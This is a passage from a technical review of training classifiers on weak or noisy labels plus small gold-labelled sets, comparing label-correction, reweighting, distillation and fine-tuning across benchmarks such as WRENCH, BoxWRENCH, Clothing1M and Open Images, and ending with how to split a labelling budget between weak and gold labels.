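The correction network for BERT has about 1.3 million parameters, while a corruption matrix for the four classes of AGNews has 12 free entries. The network can represent errors that depend on the input, but the 400 trusted examples in AGNews might not be enough for it to learn them. Zheng and colleagues used one trusted-set size per dataset, so their results can't show how small the trusted set can get before the network's flexibility stops helping.

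On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 gold images, MLC averaged 86.8 percent accuracy over two kinds of planted error at ten error rates, GLC 86.6 and Meta-Weight-Net 65.1. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 53.7, 50.5 and 40.0, and the ranking was the same on text. The averages include error rates at which most labels are wrong, where reweighting can't recover because few correct labels remain to receive the weight. The planted errors also depended only on the class, the case a matrix fits best, so a small advantage for MLC here is weak evidence of how it handles real errors.

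On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, MLC reached 75.8 percent accuracy. GLC and Meta-Weight-Net reached 73.7 in the same table, but Shu, Xie and colleagues got the same Meta-Weight-Net figure with 7,000 gold photos, while MLC had 50,000. Patrini and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 75.2 when trained on only those 50,000 photos, and training on weak labels and then gold ones scored 80.3. Even allowing for differences between papers on this dataset, a developer with 50,000 gold photos has no clear reason to prefer MLC to plain fine-tuning.

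### The methods in one experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues tested distillation and Ren and colleagues' reweighting method in the same experiments as GLC, with trusted sets of three sizes. These are the results for uniform errors.

| Dataset | Gold images | Gold-only | No correction | Reweighting | Distillation | GLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 9.0 |
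| | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| | 12,500 (25%) | 17.4 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (5%) | 82.4 | 48.8 | 68.5 | 87.5 | 42.4 |
| | 5,000 (10%) | 67.3 | 48.4 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 33.9 |
| | 12,500 (25%) | 52.2 | 45.4 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 |

*Area under the test-error curve in percent, from Hendrycks and colleagues; lower is better.*

On CIFAR-100, learned reweighting does about 20 to 27 points worse than no correction. A shortage of gold labels doesn't explain this, because the score gets worse as the trusted set grows. But in the other two papers, reweighting did about 10 points better than plain training on this dataset at 40 percent uniform errors. Some of the difference comes from the score, which also counts very low and very high error strengths, where reweighting does worst. However, the accuracies in those papers suggest an average error in the low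 fifties, not around 70. The rest of the difference probably comes from the network and training schedule, which suggests that the method is hard to get working in a new set-up.

On CIFAR-10 with flip errors, reweighting scores 21.9 (lower is better) with 2,500 gold images, against 53.3 without correction. With 12,500 gold images it scores 24.4, while training on the gold images alone scores 17.4, so the weak labels no longer help under this method.

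Distillation's accuracy closely tracks that of gold-only training. With 2,500 gold images on CIFAR-100, the teacher misclassifies more than 80% of images and the student does slightly worse. With 12,500, the student is 12 points more accurate than the teacher.

The kind of label error hardly affects these results. With 25 percent of the labels trusted, distillation's test error on CIFAR-100 is between 39.7 and 40.0 percent for uniform, flip and hierarchical errors and for labels from a weak classifier. With 5 percent trusted, it is between 87 and 89 percent for all four. If the student were learning much from the weak labels, such different mistakes should lead to different results. The student seems to have learned mostly from the teacher, so the advantage over gold-only training at larger trusted sets probably comes from the additional images, which might have helped as much without labels.

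Distillation does best against GLC when the labels come from a weak classifier. Its error is 39.7 percent with 12,500 gold images on CIFAR-100, against 40.8 for GLC, and 17.8 percent with 5,000 gold images on CIFAR-10, against 19.2 for GLC. With only 500 gold images on CIFAR-10, however, relabeling by distillation gives an error of 60.4 percent, more than double the 28.3 percent from training on all the labels without correction. GLC's error there is 26.9 percent.

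For Clothing1M, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on the weak labels for four epochs, then on both sets for four more with either GLC or distillation, repeating the gold photos more often. GLC did much better with few gold photos, but its advantage shrank as the number grew. Distillation's teacher has to learn to recognize 14 kinds of clothing from the gold photos, while GLC's matrix only has to record how often the labels from sellers' text mix up those kinds. The comparison had no baseline trained on the weak labels and then on the gold ones, so it shows only that relabeling needs more gold labels than the matrix does.

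### A cleaning network for nine million images

Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017) tested relabeling on real weak labels in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*. They used the Open Images dataset, which has 9 million photos and 6,012 classes. An image classifier gave each photo about nine labels. People checked the labels on a smaller set of photos and found that about 27 percent of the labels were wrong. Veit and colleagues used about 40,000 of the checked photos as the trusted set.

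Their cleaning network learns from photos that have both a weak label and a checked one. It takes a photo's features and its full list of weak labels, and predicts a correction to add to the list. With no checked labels, the correction stays near zero and the weak labels pass through unchanged. This is a safer starting point than a teacher, which has to learn the whole task before its labels are useful. The full list helps the network predict errors, since a photo labeled "ball game" is often wrongly labeled "team sport" as well.

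Veit and colleagues then trained an image classifier on the cleaned labels for the 9 million photos and the checked labels for the rest. They compared this with fine-tuning the last layer of a weakly trained network on the checked photos.

| Training | Average precision, all labels pooled | Mean over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-only | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Weak, then fine-tuning on checked labels | 85.9 | 61.5 |
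| Weak, then fine-tuning on a 9:1 mix of weak and checked labels | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Cleaning network and classifier together | 87.7 | 62.4 |

*Percent, from Veit and colleagues; higher is better.*

Fine-tuning on the checked labels improved the common classes but made the average class slightly worse, because many classes have very few checked examples. The cleaning network improved on weak-only training by 3.9 points when all labels count equally, but by only 0.6 when all classes count equally. The gain was largest for classes in which 20 to 80 percent of the weak labels were wrong. When nearly every label of a class is wrong, the checked photos contain almost no true examples from which to learn a correction.

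The cleaning network did better than weak-then-gold training here, but Veit and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer and used only one trusted-set size. That set of 40,000 photos is also large compared with the complaints case, although it amounts to fewer than seven photos per class. Each photo has about 12 checked labels, so the average class has roughly 80 checked labels, and rare classes have far fewer. People checked only labels that the automatic classifier had proposed, so the scores measure how well a method rejects wrong labels, not whether it finds the ones the classifier missed.

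### Email intents with 1 and 10 percent gold labels

*Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compared most of these approaches at several trusted-set sizes. The task was to detect whether an email contains a request for information, a meeting proposal or a promise to act, using the mailboxes of 279 employees at one company. Weak labels came from users' actions, such as a reply with an attachment, which marked the original email as a request for information.

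The rules were right 63 to 71 percent of the time on a balanced sample, and nearly all their mistakes were false positives. Only 36 of every 100 emails marked as requests were requests, while 99 of every 100 unmarked emails were not. The rule marked about 39 percent of non-requests as requests but missed only 3 percent of true requests. Because these flip rates are so unequal, a model trained on the uncorrected labels will predict "request" far too often, and a matrix should help.

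Hydra, a method from Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues, first corrects the weak labels with GLC. It then trains a shared text encoder with separate output layers for gold and weak labels, so that mistakes in the weak labels do not directly train the layer that makes the final predictions. Training starts with gold labels only and gradually adds weakly labeled emails, beginning with those that fit the model best.

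| Training | 1% gold labels | 10% gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-only | 58 | 58 |
| Gold-only | 56 | 65 |
| Pooled | 59 | 65 |
| Weak-then-gold | 59 | 66 |
| Pooled, with gold labels weighted 10 to 1 | 60 | 67 |
| GLC | 60 | 68 |
| Hydra | 64 | 72 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three intents and two kinds of text encoder, from the results in Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues. A coin toss would score 50.*

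Ten percent is 474 to 1,800 gold labels, depending on the intent, and 1 percent is about 40 to 160. Gold-only training is slightly worse than weak-only training at 1 percent and 7 points better at 10 percent. GLC leads weak-then-gold training by about 2 points at 10 percent, but three quarters of that lead comes from one of the six combinations of intent and encoder. In that combination, requests for information with the simpler encoder, GLC scores 69 and weak-then-gold training scores 61. In the other five, the two are within 2 points. Each test set has 336 to 1,010 emails, so a single accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 to 2.6 points.

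Hydra's lead is larger, and only part of it comes from the matrix. Without the GLC step, Hydra still averages 69 percent with the larger trusted set and 63 percent with the smaller one. Most of its advantage at 1 percent therefore comes from the separate output layers and the gradual schedule. The best weight on the weak labels was ten times the weight on the gold labels when gold labels made up 1 or 3 percent of the data, and the two weights were equal from 5 percent upward. The simple model of systematic errors predicts a shift in this direction.

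More weak labels also helped. With 1,800 gold labels for requests, Hydra's accuracy rose from 69 percent with no weak labels to 74 percent with 9,720, stayed at 74 with 12,960, and rose to 80 with 16,200. The last increase amounts to about 20 emails in a test set of 336, so much of it may be due to chance.

Weak labels from this company also helped detect meeting proposals in emails from another company, Enron. They raised accuracy from 71 to 75 percent with 82 gold labels from Enron, and from 72 to 82 percent with 908. With gold labels alone, accuracy barely improved between the two sizes, which suggests that the encoder, not the number of labels, was limiting it. A pretrained language model might have achieved much of the same gain without weak labels.

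The email counts also leave out the gold labels used to choose settings. For meeting proposals, the 1 percent condition has about 83 gold labels for training and 1,008 for validation. In that condition, Hydra averaged 65 percent accuracy over the two encoders, the same as gold-only training on 908 labels with the same validation set. Hydra therefore saved about 825 training labels, but both methods used more labels than that for validation.

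## Benchmarks of rule-written weak labels against fine-tuning on gold labels alone

The gold labels that the email study set aside for validation could have gone into training instead. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared this option with five weak-label methods on eight English text datasets and concluded that earlier papers had greatly overestimated the benefits of those methods.

The datasets come from WRENCH, a 2021 benchmark in which short hand-written programs produce the weak labels. One rule marks a film review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another finds people in news articles by looking for any of 7,559 first names followed by a capitalized word. When several rules apply to the same text, a majority vote decides its label.

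| Dataset | Task | Classes | Weakly labeled examples | Score of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | News topics | 4 | 96,000 | 81 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 20,000 | 74 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 2 | 30,400 | 73 |
| TREC | Types of question | 6 | 4,965 | 63 |
| SemEval | Relations in web text | 9 | 1,749 | 77 |
| ChemProt | Chemical relations | 10 | 12,861 | 55 |
| CoNLL-03 | Names in news | 4 | 14,041 | 60 |
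| OntoNotes | Names in mixed text | 18 | 115,812 | 59 |

*Accuracy of the majority vote in percent, or F1 for the two name-marking tasks, from Zhu and colleagues.*

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for every method and ran each experiment five times. They took the gold examples from the validation sets, using 5 to 50 per class, or 50 to 500 sentences for the name-marking tasks. The weak-label methods were training on the weak labels alone, learned reweighting, Meta Label Correction, and two self-training methods called BOND and COSINE. COSINE, which had the best published results on WRENCH, trains on the weak labels and then retrains on the model's own confident predictions. An extra loss term pushes examples with the same predicted label toward similar internal representations.

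### Validation or training

Without gold validation labels, these methods barely improved on the rules. Most needed only a handful of gold examples, and the gains usually leveled off at about 30 examples per class or 200 sentences. Zhu and colleagues then compared using the gold examples for validation with training on them.

With fewer than 5 gold examples per class, COSINE beat gold-only training. At 10 per class, gold-only training with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, beat COSINE on three of the four datasets of news, reviews and questions. On AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 per class, although gold-only training with a different kind of add-on had overtaken it. On the two relation tasks, gold-only training mostly needed 10 to 20 examples per class to catch up. For marking names, it needed 50 gold sentences on CoNLL-03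 and 400 on OntoNotes, where 400 is 0.3 percent of the number of weakly labeled sentences.

Gold-only training could probably do better than this, because Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset. They cite a 2021 few-shot method that reached 85.9 percent accuracy on AGNews with four gold examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 gold validation examples to reach 84.2 percent.

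However, COSINE used its gold examples only to choose settings, so ten examples per class is not a crossover point. A developer with both kinds of label can also train on both.

### Adding a gold stage

Zhu and colleagues next added a stage of fine-tuning on gold labels to three of the methods. Plain training on the weak labels gained the most from this stage, and with it matched or beat COSINE and learned reweighting on every dataset, even with 5 gold examples per class. Plain training was also faster. On AGNews, training on the weak labels took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.6 for COSINE and 2 for reweighting.

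With 50 gold examples per class, or 500 sentences, the weak labels still helped, but the gain was less than 1 percent on six of the eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the six classification datasets.

| Dataset | Gold-only, 5 per class | Weak-only | Weak-then-gold | Gold-only, 50 per class | Weak-only | Weak-then-gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
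| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

*Test accuracy in percent, from the replication by Zhang and colleagues. Weak-only training uses the gold examples to decide when to stop. SemEval has only about 20 gold examples per class, so its right-hand columns use fewer than 50.*

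At 5 examples per class, the better method that uses weak labels scores 9 to 21 points higher than gold-only training. At 50 per class, the lead is gone on AGNews, Yelp and TREC. It is 3 points on ChemProt and 2 points on IMDb, where gold-only accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs. On SemEval the lead is still 6 points, but that comparison uses fewer gold labels. Weak labels help slightly more in the replication than in the original study, but their advantage shrinks rapidly in both.

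With 5 gold examples per class (20 in total on AGNews and 10 on IMDb), the gold stage reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran this stage for 6,000 steps regardless of the number of gold examples, and the replication used the same number of steps. Under the simple model of systematic errors, the gold stage should be short when gold labels are this few, so stopping sooner might have raised the weak-then-gold results and therefore the measured value of weak labels.

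### Why the model does not simply copy the rules

A model trained in the ordinary way on weak labels alone outperforms the rules that produced them. Zhu and colleagues suspected that pretraining was responsible, so they repeated the weak stage with two versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words, compared with the 100 billion they give for the standard model. During training, they tracked how well each model matched the weak labels and the gold labels.

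The models with little pretraining learned the weak labels faster than the gold ones, and throughout training they struggled to do better than the rules. The standard model matched the gold labels better than the weak ones until it began to learn the rules' mistakes. The 10-million-word model has the same architecture as the standard one, so model size can't explain the difference. Pretraining on more text seems to make a model learn general patterns of language before it learns a rule's keywords.

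More pretraining makes weak labels more useful, because the model copies fewer of their errors, but it also reduces the number of gold examples that gold-only training needs. These effects move the crossover point in opposite directions, and the experiment does not show which is larger. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its crossover points are a poor guide for a company that fine-tunes a 2026 model.

### Gold examples that contradict the weak labels

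In a second experiment, on the gold stage, Zhu and colleagues varied the agreement ratio, which is the share of gold examples whose gold and weak labels agree. If the rules label a complaint as "delivery" and the expert agrees, the model learns little new from the gold label, but if the expert disagrees, the gold label corrects one of the rules' mistakes.

Accuracy was highest when around 50 percent of the gold examples agreed with their weak labels, and it fell substantially once more than 70 percent did. Gold examples that all contradicted the weak labels also worked fairly well on most datasets, so most of the correction comes from the contradictions. The exception was TREC, where the rules are right 63 percent of the time and a model that sees only contradictions may learn to avoid their answer.

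In the complaints case, the weak labels are about 80 percent accurate, so a random sample of 100 gold complaints has an agreement ratio near 80 percent, with about 20 contradictions. That ratio is already in the range where accuracy falls. The company cannot fix this just by selecting better examples, because it learns that a weak label is wrong only after paying the expert. Finding 50 contradictions would take about 250 gold labels, and a company that had bought 250 would do better to train on all of them. Zhu and colleagues could set the ratio freely because they drew from validation sets that already had both kinds of label.

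The finding is more useful for choosing which complaints to send to the expert. The expert is more likely to contradict the weak label when the rules conflict or when a partly trained model disagrees with that label. Complaints chosen this way would not represent complaints in general, so the company would need a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

### A benchmark with harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2025 with a benchmark called BoxWRENCH. They argued that WRENCH favors gold-only training because its tasks have few classes, mostly of similar size, and need little specialist knowledge. They also thought better rules would help.

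Results on the older datasets largely matched the earlier ones. Gold-only training caught up at fewer than 200 gold labels on four of the six classification datasets. It needed more than 1,000 on two of the new datasets, Banking77 (questions to a bank) and Amazon31 (product reviews in 31 categories). On Claude9 (sentences from terms of service), it had not caught up after using all 200 available gold labels.

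Part of the contrast with the earlier study comes from the number of classes. One thousand gold labels provide only 13 per class on Banking77 and 32 per class on Amazon31, while 200 labels provide 50 per class on AGNews.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Per class | Gold-only | Weak-then-gold | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 3 | 57.1 | 75.2 | 18.1 |
| | 500 | 6.5 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
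| | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 1.6 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 2.5 |
| | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 0.7 |
| | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.2 |
| MASSIVE18 | 127 | 7 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| | 254 | 14 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 2.5 |
| | 1,016 | 56 | 88.3 | 88.2 | −0.1 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 100 | 10 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 12.1 |
| | 401 | 40 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 4.2 |
| | 803 | 80 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude9 (macro F1) | 100 | 11 | 25.6 | 49.3 | 23.7 |
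| | 200 | 22 | 34.9 | 55.8 | 20.9 |

*Test accuracy in percent unless marked, from Zhang and colleagues; per-class counts and leads calculated from their figures. MASSIVE18 contains requests to a voice assistant.*

With 12 to 14 gold labels per class, weak labels add between 1.6 and 2.5 points on Banking77, Amazon31 and MASSIVE18, the three datasets with the most classes. That is close to what one would expect from the older benchmark, so the dispute over these datasets is largely about how to count gold labels. The crossover on Amazon31 comes late, but from about 1,450 gold labels onward weak-then-gold training leads by less than a point, a difference a developer would hardly notice.

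A bank with 77 kinds of question needs about 1,000 gold labels, or 13 per class, before it can ignore its weak labels. With only 250 gold labels, ignoring the weak ones would lower its accuracy by 18 points. A company with five categories reaches 13 gold labels per class with 65 in total.

### What the count per class leaves unexplained

Weak labels help much more on ChemProt and Claude9 than one would expect from the number of classes. With 10 gold labels per class, they add 12 points on ChemProt, about five times as much as on Amazon31 with 12 gold labels per class. ChemProt and Claude9 are the two tasks that need an expert, and Claude9 is also heavily unbalanced.

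Class imbalance probably explains most of the Claude9 result. Gold-only training gets just two or three examples of each rare class, while the rules search 5,469 sentences for suspicious wording and supply rare-class examples that a random sample would miss. The comparison may therefore overstate the value of the weak labels, because the developer could instead use the rules to find sentences for the expert to label. Gold-only training on those sentences would be a stronger baseline than training on a random sample.

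The method of combining the rules also matters on this dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared majority voting with statistical models that estimate each rule's reliability from how often the rules agree. With 200 gold labels, weak-then-gold training reached a macro F1 of 0.58 with majority voting but only 0.35 with FlyingSquid, one of the statistical models. Gold-only training also scored 0.35, so the weak labels gave no benefit when FlyingSquid combined the rules.

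On ChemProt, specialist knowledge is the likelier reason. A rule about cofactors may teach the model something that RoBERTa did not learn from pretraining on general text. But when Zhang and colleagues used SciBERT, which is pretrained on scientific papers, the crossover point was even higher. If specialist knowledge were the only reason, SciBERT should have needed the rules less. The result fits the finding that better pretraining helps a model learn from weak labels without copying their errors, but it comes from a single dataset.

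### Better rules on ChemProt

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the rules shifts the crossover point. A doctoral student in neuroscience advised them on rewriting the ChemProt rules. Some of the original faults were trivial. The rule that looked for "not" also matched "notable", and the word "induce" was too common to indicate any one relation. The new rules also used the distance between the chemical and the protein in the sentence.

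The original rules labeled 86 percent of the test examples and were right on 55 percent of those. The new rules labeled 81 percent and were right on 63 percent. The crossover point on F1 rose from about 800 gold labels (80 per class) to about 1,600 (160 per class). The improvement was smaller on accuracy.

The paper's F1 figures for this dataset are doubtful because the table that reports them shows the accuracy of gold-only training barely changing between 100 and 1,607 gold labels, from 59.5 to 61.3 percent, while another table shows it rising from 50.4 to 81.6 percent. Both can't be right, and the second table is much closer to the replication, so its accuracy results are the safer guide. In those results, weak-then-gold training leads gold-only training by half a point at 803 gold labels and 0.4 points at 1,607, which is within the variation between runs. Better rules did make weak labels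 more useful with a few hundred gold labels, but the doubling of the crossover point depends on differences too small to matter to a developer.

Writing good rules also takes an expert's time, which could go into gold labels instead. Zhu and colleagues object to rule-written labels in general on these grounds, arguing that someone has to know the subject and also be able to turn that knowledge into a program.

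### Reusing English rules in other languages

Rules have an advantage over gold labels if a developer can reuse them on other data without rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MASSIVE18, which has the same requests in dozens of languages. They machine-translated the Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the English rules, and trained a Chinese or Japanese model on the resulting weak labels. Training on gold labels alone needed more than 1,000 labels in the target language, or over 55 per class, to match this model. The weak labels worked about as well as those for the original English requests, so translation errors did little harm.

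To imitate a language with little data, the researchers kept only a fifth of the Norwegian requests and replaced the rest with weakly labeled English requests translated into Norwegian. Gold-only training then needed more than 1,500 gold labels to catch up, or more than 83 per class. The same rules also helped on a finer version of the task, with 60 classes instead of 18. The researchers picked a finer class at random within the group the rules had chosen, and gold-only training still needed more than 500 labels to catch up, or about 8 per class.

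Among the benchmarks with more classes and more even class sizes, these are the best results for weak labels, because the rules take no extra work in each new language. The results are optimistic, though, because the requests in each language are translations of one another, whereas real customers in different countries ask for different things. A developer who already has gold labels in English could also translate those examples, which would give gold-only training in the new language a better start.

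### Hand labels at Google

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger crossover point, at a time before most companies used pretrained language models. Google used weak labels to train two content classifiers, one for a particular topic and one for references to a category of product. An engineer wrote ten rules for the topic classifier, which the system applied to 684,000 unlabeled examples, and eight for the product classifier, which it applied to 6.5 million. Training on hand labels alone required about 80,000 labels to match the topic classifier and about 12,000 to match the product classifier.

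The classifiers were logistic regressions with no pretraining, so they had to learn from the labels much of what RoBERTa learns from general text. Positives were also rare, making up 0.86 and 1.48 percent of the test examples in the two tasks. If the training examples had the same proportions, 80,000 hand labels would contain about 690 positives and 12,000 would contain about 180. Measured in positive examples, the crossover is high but not out of line with ChemProt's.

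The rules were also unusually good, because many drew on Google's own resources, such as its Knowledge Graph and models built for other tasks. Bach and colleagues also tested only the rules that used the same kind of information as the finished classifier, mostly text patterns. With those rules, F1 was 86 percent of that of a classifier trained on the hand-labeled development sets for topics, and 63 percent for products. With the full set of rules, it was 118 percent for topics and 105 percent for products. An ordinary company with keyword rules should therefore expect results closer to the lower figures.

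The product result also seems inconsistent with the engineer's 14,000 hand-labeled development examples. A classifier trained on them scored about 5 percent lower than the weakly supervised one, though 12,000 hand labels were supposed to be enough to match it. The two hand-labeled sets may have come from different samples.

### Finding objects in images

Research on images had reached a similar conclusion three years before Zhu and colleagues. In weakly supervised object localization, a model must mark where an object is, but its training labels only name the object. The usual methods train a classifier on the names and then identify which parts of the image most influenced its prediction. The oldest of these methods, class activation mapping, dates from 2016.

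*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) showed that weakly supervised localization methods had relied on images with marked locations to choose their settings, in amounts that varied from paper to paper. When all methods were tuned on the same marked images, five newer ones did no better on average than class activation mapping. The researchers then trained a simple model on the marked images alone.

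| Dataset | Marked images per class | Best weakly supervised result | Gold-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 5 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| OpenImages | 25 | 59.5 | 68.7 |

*Localization score in percent, averaged over three networks, from *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*.*

Gold-only training outperformed class activation mapping with one or two marked images per class on the bird dataset and OpenImages, and with eight to ten on ImageNet. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), revised the score and set aside a fifth of the marked images to choose the gold-only model's settings. Gold-only training then needed one marked image per class to outperform class activation mapping on the first two datasets and three on ImageNet, which is 3,000 images across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

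The weak labels here name the object in a photo but don't give its location, which the model has to predict. A classifier can also recognize a duck from its head alone. On the bird photos, class activation mapping with random settings scored 45 percent, while always guessing the center of the image scored 54 percent. Neither paper combined the two kinds of label, though the journal version proposes doing so in future work. The results show that a few gold labels beat these weak ones, but not whether the names would have helped a model that also had gold labels.

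### When language models write the weak labels

The rules so far were all written by people, but a language model can now label text directly from a description of the task for very little money. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labeled test examples poorly on ChemProt and Claude9 and well on Amazon31, though it may have seen the Amazon31 reviews in training. They also asked it to write rules, which covered more examples than the human rules on three of four datasets but were less accurate on all four. On Claude9, the human rules were 91 percent accurate where they gave a label, and GPT-4o's were 15 percent accurate. Newer models may do much better.

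*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) measures the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which gold-only training overtakes training on weak labels. The weak labels come from BiomedCLIP, a model that links medical images to text. On PatchCamelyon, where the task is to recognize tumors in tissue images, training on the weak labels levels off at an AUC of about 0.84. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Gold-only training reaches 0.832 with 50 gold labels and 0.868 with 100, so the crossover lies between 50 and 100 labels. With 10 gold labels, adding the weak labels raises AUC by up to 0.267. On chest X-rays, where the model predicts 15 labels, the crossover lies between 250 and 500 gold images.

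Beyond the crossover, weak labels lowered scores, and adding more of them lowered scores further. With 5,000 gold labels on PatchCamelyon, training on gold labels alone scored 0.970. Adding 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 weak labels lowered this to 0.954, 0.937 and 0.874. The pattern resembles the effect of unweighted pooling, so giving the weak labels a small enough weight might avoid most of the loss.

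Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels were less accurate than those trained on gold labels, varied more from run to run, and stopped improving earlier. Filtering out uncertain labels and combining several models only partly solved these problems. Lu and Smith attribute what remained to errors that, like those of hand-written rules, are not random.

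Two studies from 2026 compare large numbers of weak labels with a fixed number of human labels. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), training on 1,497 human labels gave an F1 about 3 points higher than training on the same number of labels from a language model. Using all 11,451 of the language model's labels, 7.6 times as many, still left a gap of 1.1 to 2.3 points. But choosing the language model and labeling the tweets cost less than $0.70, so a developer on a tight budget might accept the gap at any realistic price for human labels.

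*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It compares two training sets for a model that finds the accounting rule relevant to a passage: 1,616 pairs checked by people and 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. The human-checked pairs gave better results on rules that had appeared in training, and the machine-labeled pairs gave better results on rules that had not. There were only 25 unseen rules, and all the confidence intervals overlapped. The test is too small to show that the two sets are equally good, but it suggests that agreement between models is a useful filter.

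*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also uses gold labels to produce its weak labels. The task is to train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations learns from 500 gold preferences and then labels more pairs. On one dataset of human preferences, with language models of several sizes, training on gold labels alone took between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to match training on the weak labels, or two to five times the 500 used by the classifier. This estimate is conservative, according to the paper, because the experiments used the training method most sensitive to wrong labels.

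## Splitting a labeling budget for language models taught by smaller models

A developer can have a smaller language model write as many weak labels as the budget allows, but money spent on them leaves less for expert labels. The benchmarks of rule-written labels treated weak labels as free and measured how many gold labels make them redundant. In 2024, Mallen and Belrose put a price on both kinds of label and studied how to divide the budget between them.

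Their experiment builds on weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong model fine-tuned on a smaller model's labels often ends up more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on gold labels was recovered. If the small model labels 80 percent of complaints correctly, and the large model labels 92 percent correctly after training on gold labels and 86 percent after training on weak ones, it has recovered half the gap. On 22 two-class language tasks, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half. On the preference data behind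 ChatGPT's reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model learned most of the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to show which of its abilities the developer wants it to use. A few trusted labels might show that just as well, so developers can't tell from this finding which kind of label to buy.

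### Pricing both kinds of label

Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on labels from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion. The tasks were language benchmarks turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an ending fits a described scene. They priced a gold label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10, in fictitious dollars defined by the price of a gold label. They had in mind tasks where a gold label costs far more than one real dollar. The budget does not include the 8,000 gold labels used to train the weak supervisor.

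Mallen and Belrose trained the model on weak labels first and then on gold labels. For each budget, they tried a range of splits between the two kinds of label. Each stage of training stopped when the model no longer improved on held-out labels of the same kind, and those held-out labels counted toward the budget.

| Budget | Gold-only accuracy | Best split: accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Gold labels |
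|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50 | 60 | 1.0 | 170 | 0 |
| $65 | at most 56 | 70 | 1.0 | 650 | 0 |
| $257 | at most 63 | 77 | 0.9 | 1,220 | 135 |
| $1,025 | 80 | 82 | 0.3 | 420 | 980 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 87 | 0.0 | 0 | 4,097 |

*Test accuracy in percent, averaged over three tasks, from Mallen and Belrose. Label counts are calculated from the budgets and weak shares.*

The weak share is the fraction of labels that are weak, not the fraction of the budget spent on them. At $257 and a share of 0.9, the developer buys about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 gold ones for $135, so the gold labels take more than half the budget. At $1,025, the 420 weak labels cost $42, or 4 percent of the budget. The counts are approximate because the shares are rounded to one decimal place. At $257, the number of gold labels could be from about 90 to 165.

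The gold-only column comes from a second set of results, in which weak labels cost $0.50. At that price, the best use of $1,025 was to buy only gold labels, and the model scored 80 percent. The best split of $257 scored 63 percent, so training on gold labels alone would have scored at most that. When weak labels cost $0.10, the best split of $257 therefore beats gold-only training by at least 14 points.

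Here gold-only training comes within 2 points of the best split at about 1,000 gold labels, or 500 per class. On the older text benchmarks, RoBERTa mostly needed fewer than 200 gold labels to make the weak ones redundant. The difference is probably due in part to the tasks, since a news article's topic shows in its vocabulary but the plausibility of an ending does not. Mallen and Belrose also gave Llama a new output layer with random starting weights, so some of the labels go into teaching the model how to give its answer.

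### Why the best split changes with the budget

In the first of three regimes that Mallen and Belrose describe, with budgets up to about $64, the best plan is to buy only weak labels. Llama's accuracy stays close to chance with 65 gold labels, some of them held back for early stopping, but reaches 70 percent with 650 weak labels. The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to train the model close to convergence, and at this stage even an unreliable label improves the model on average.

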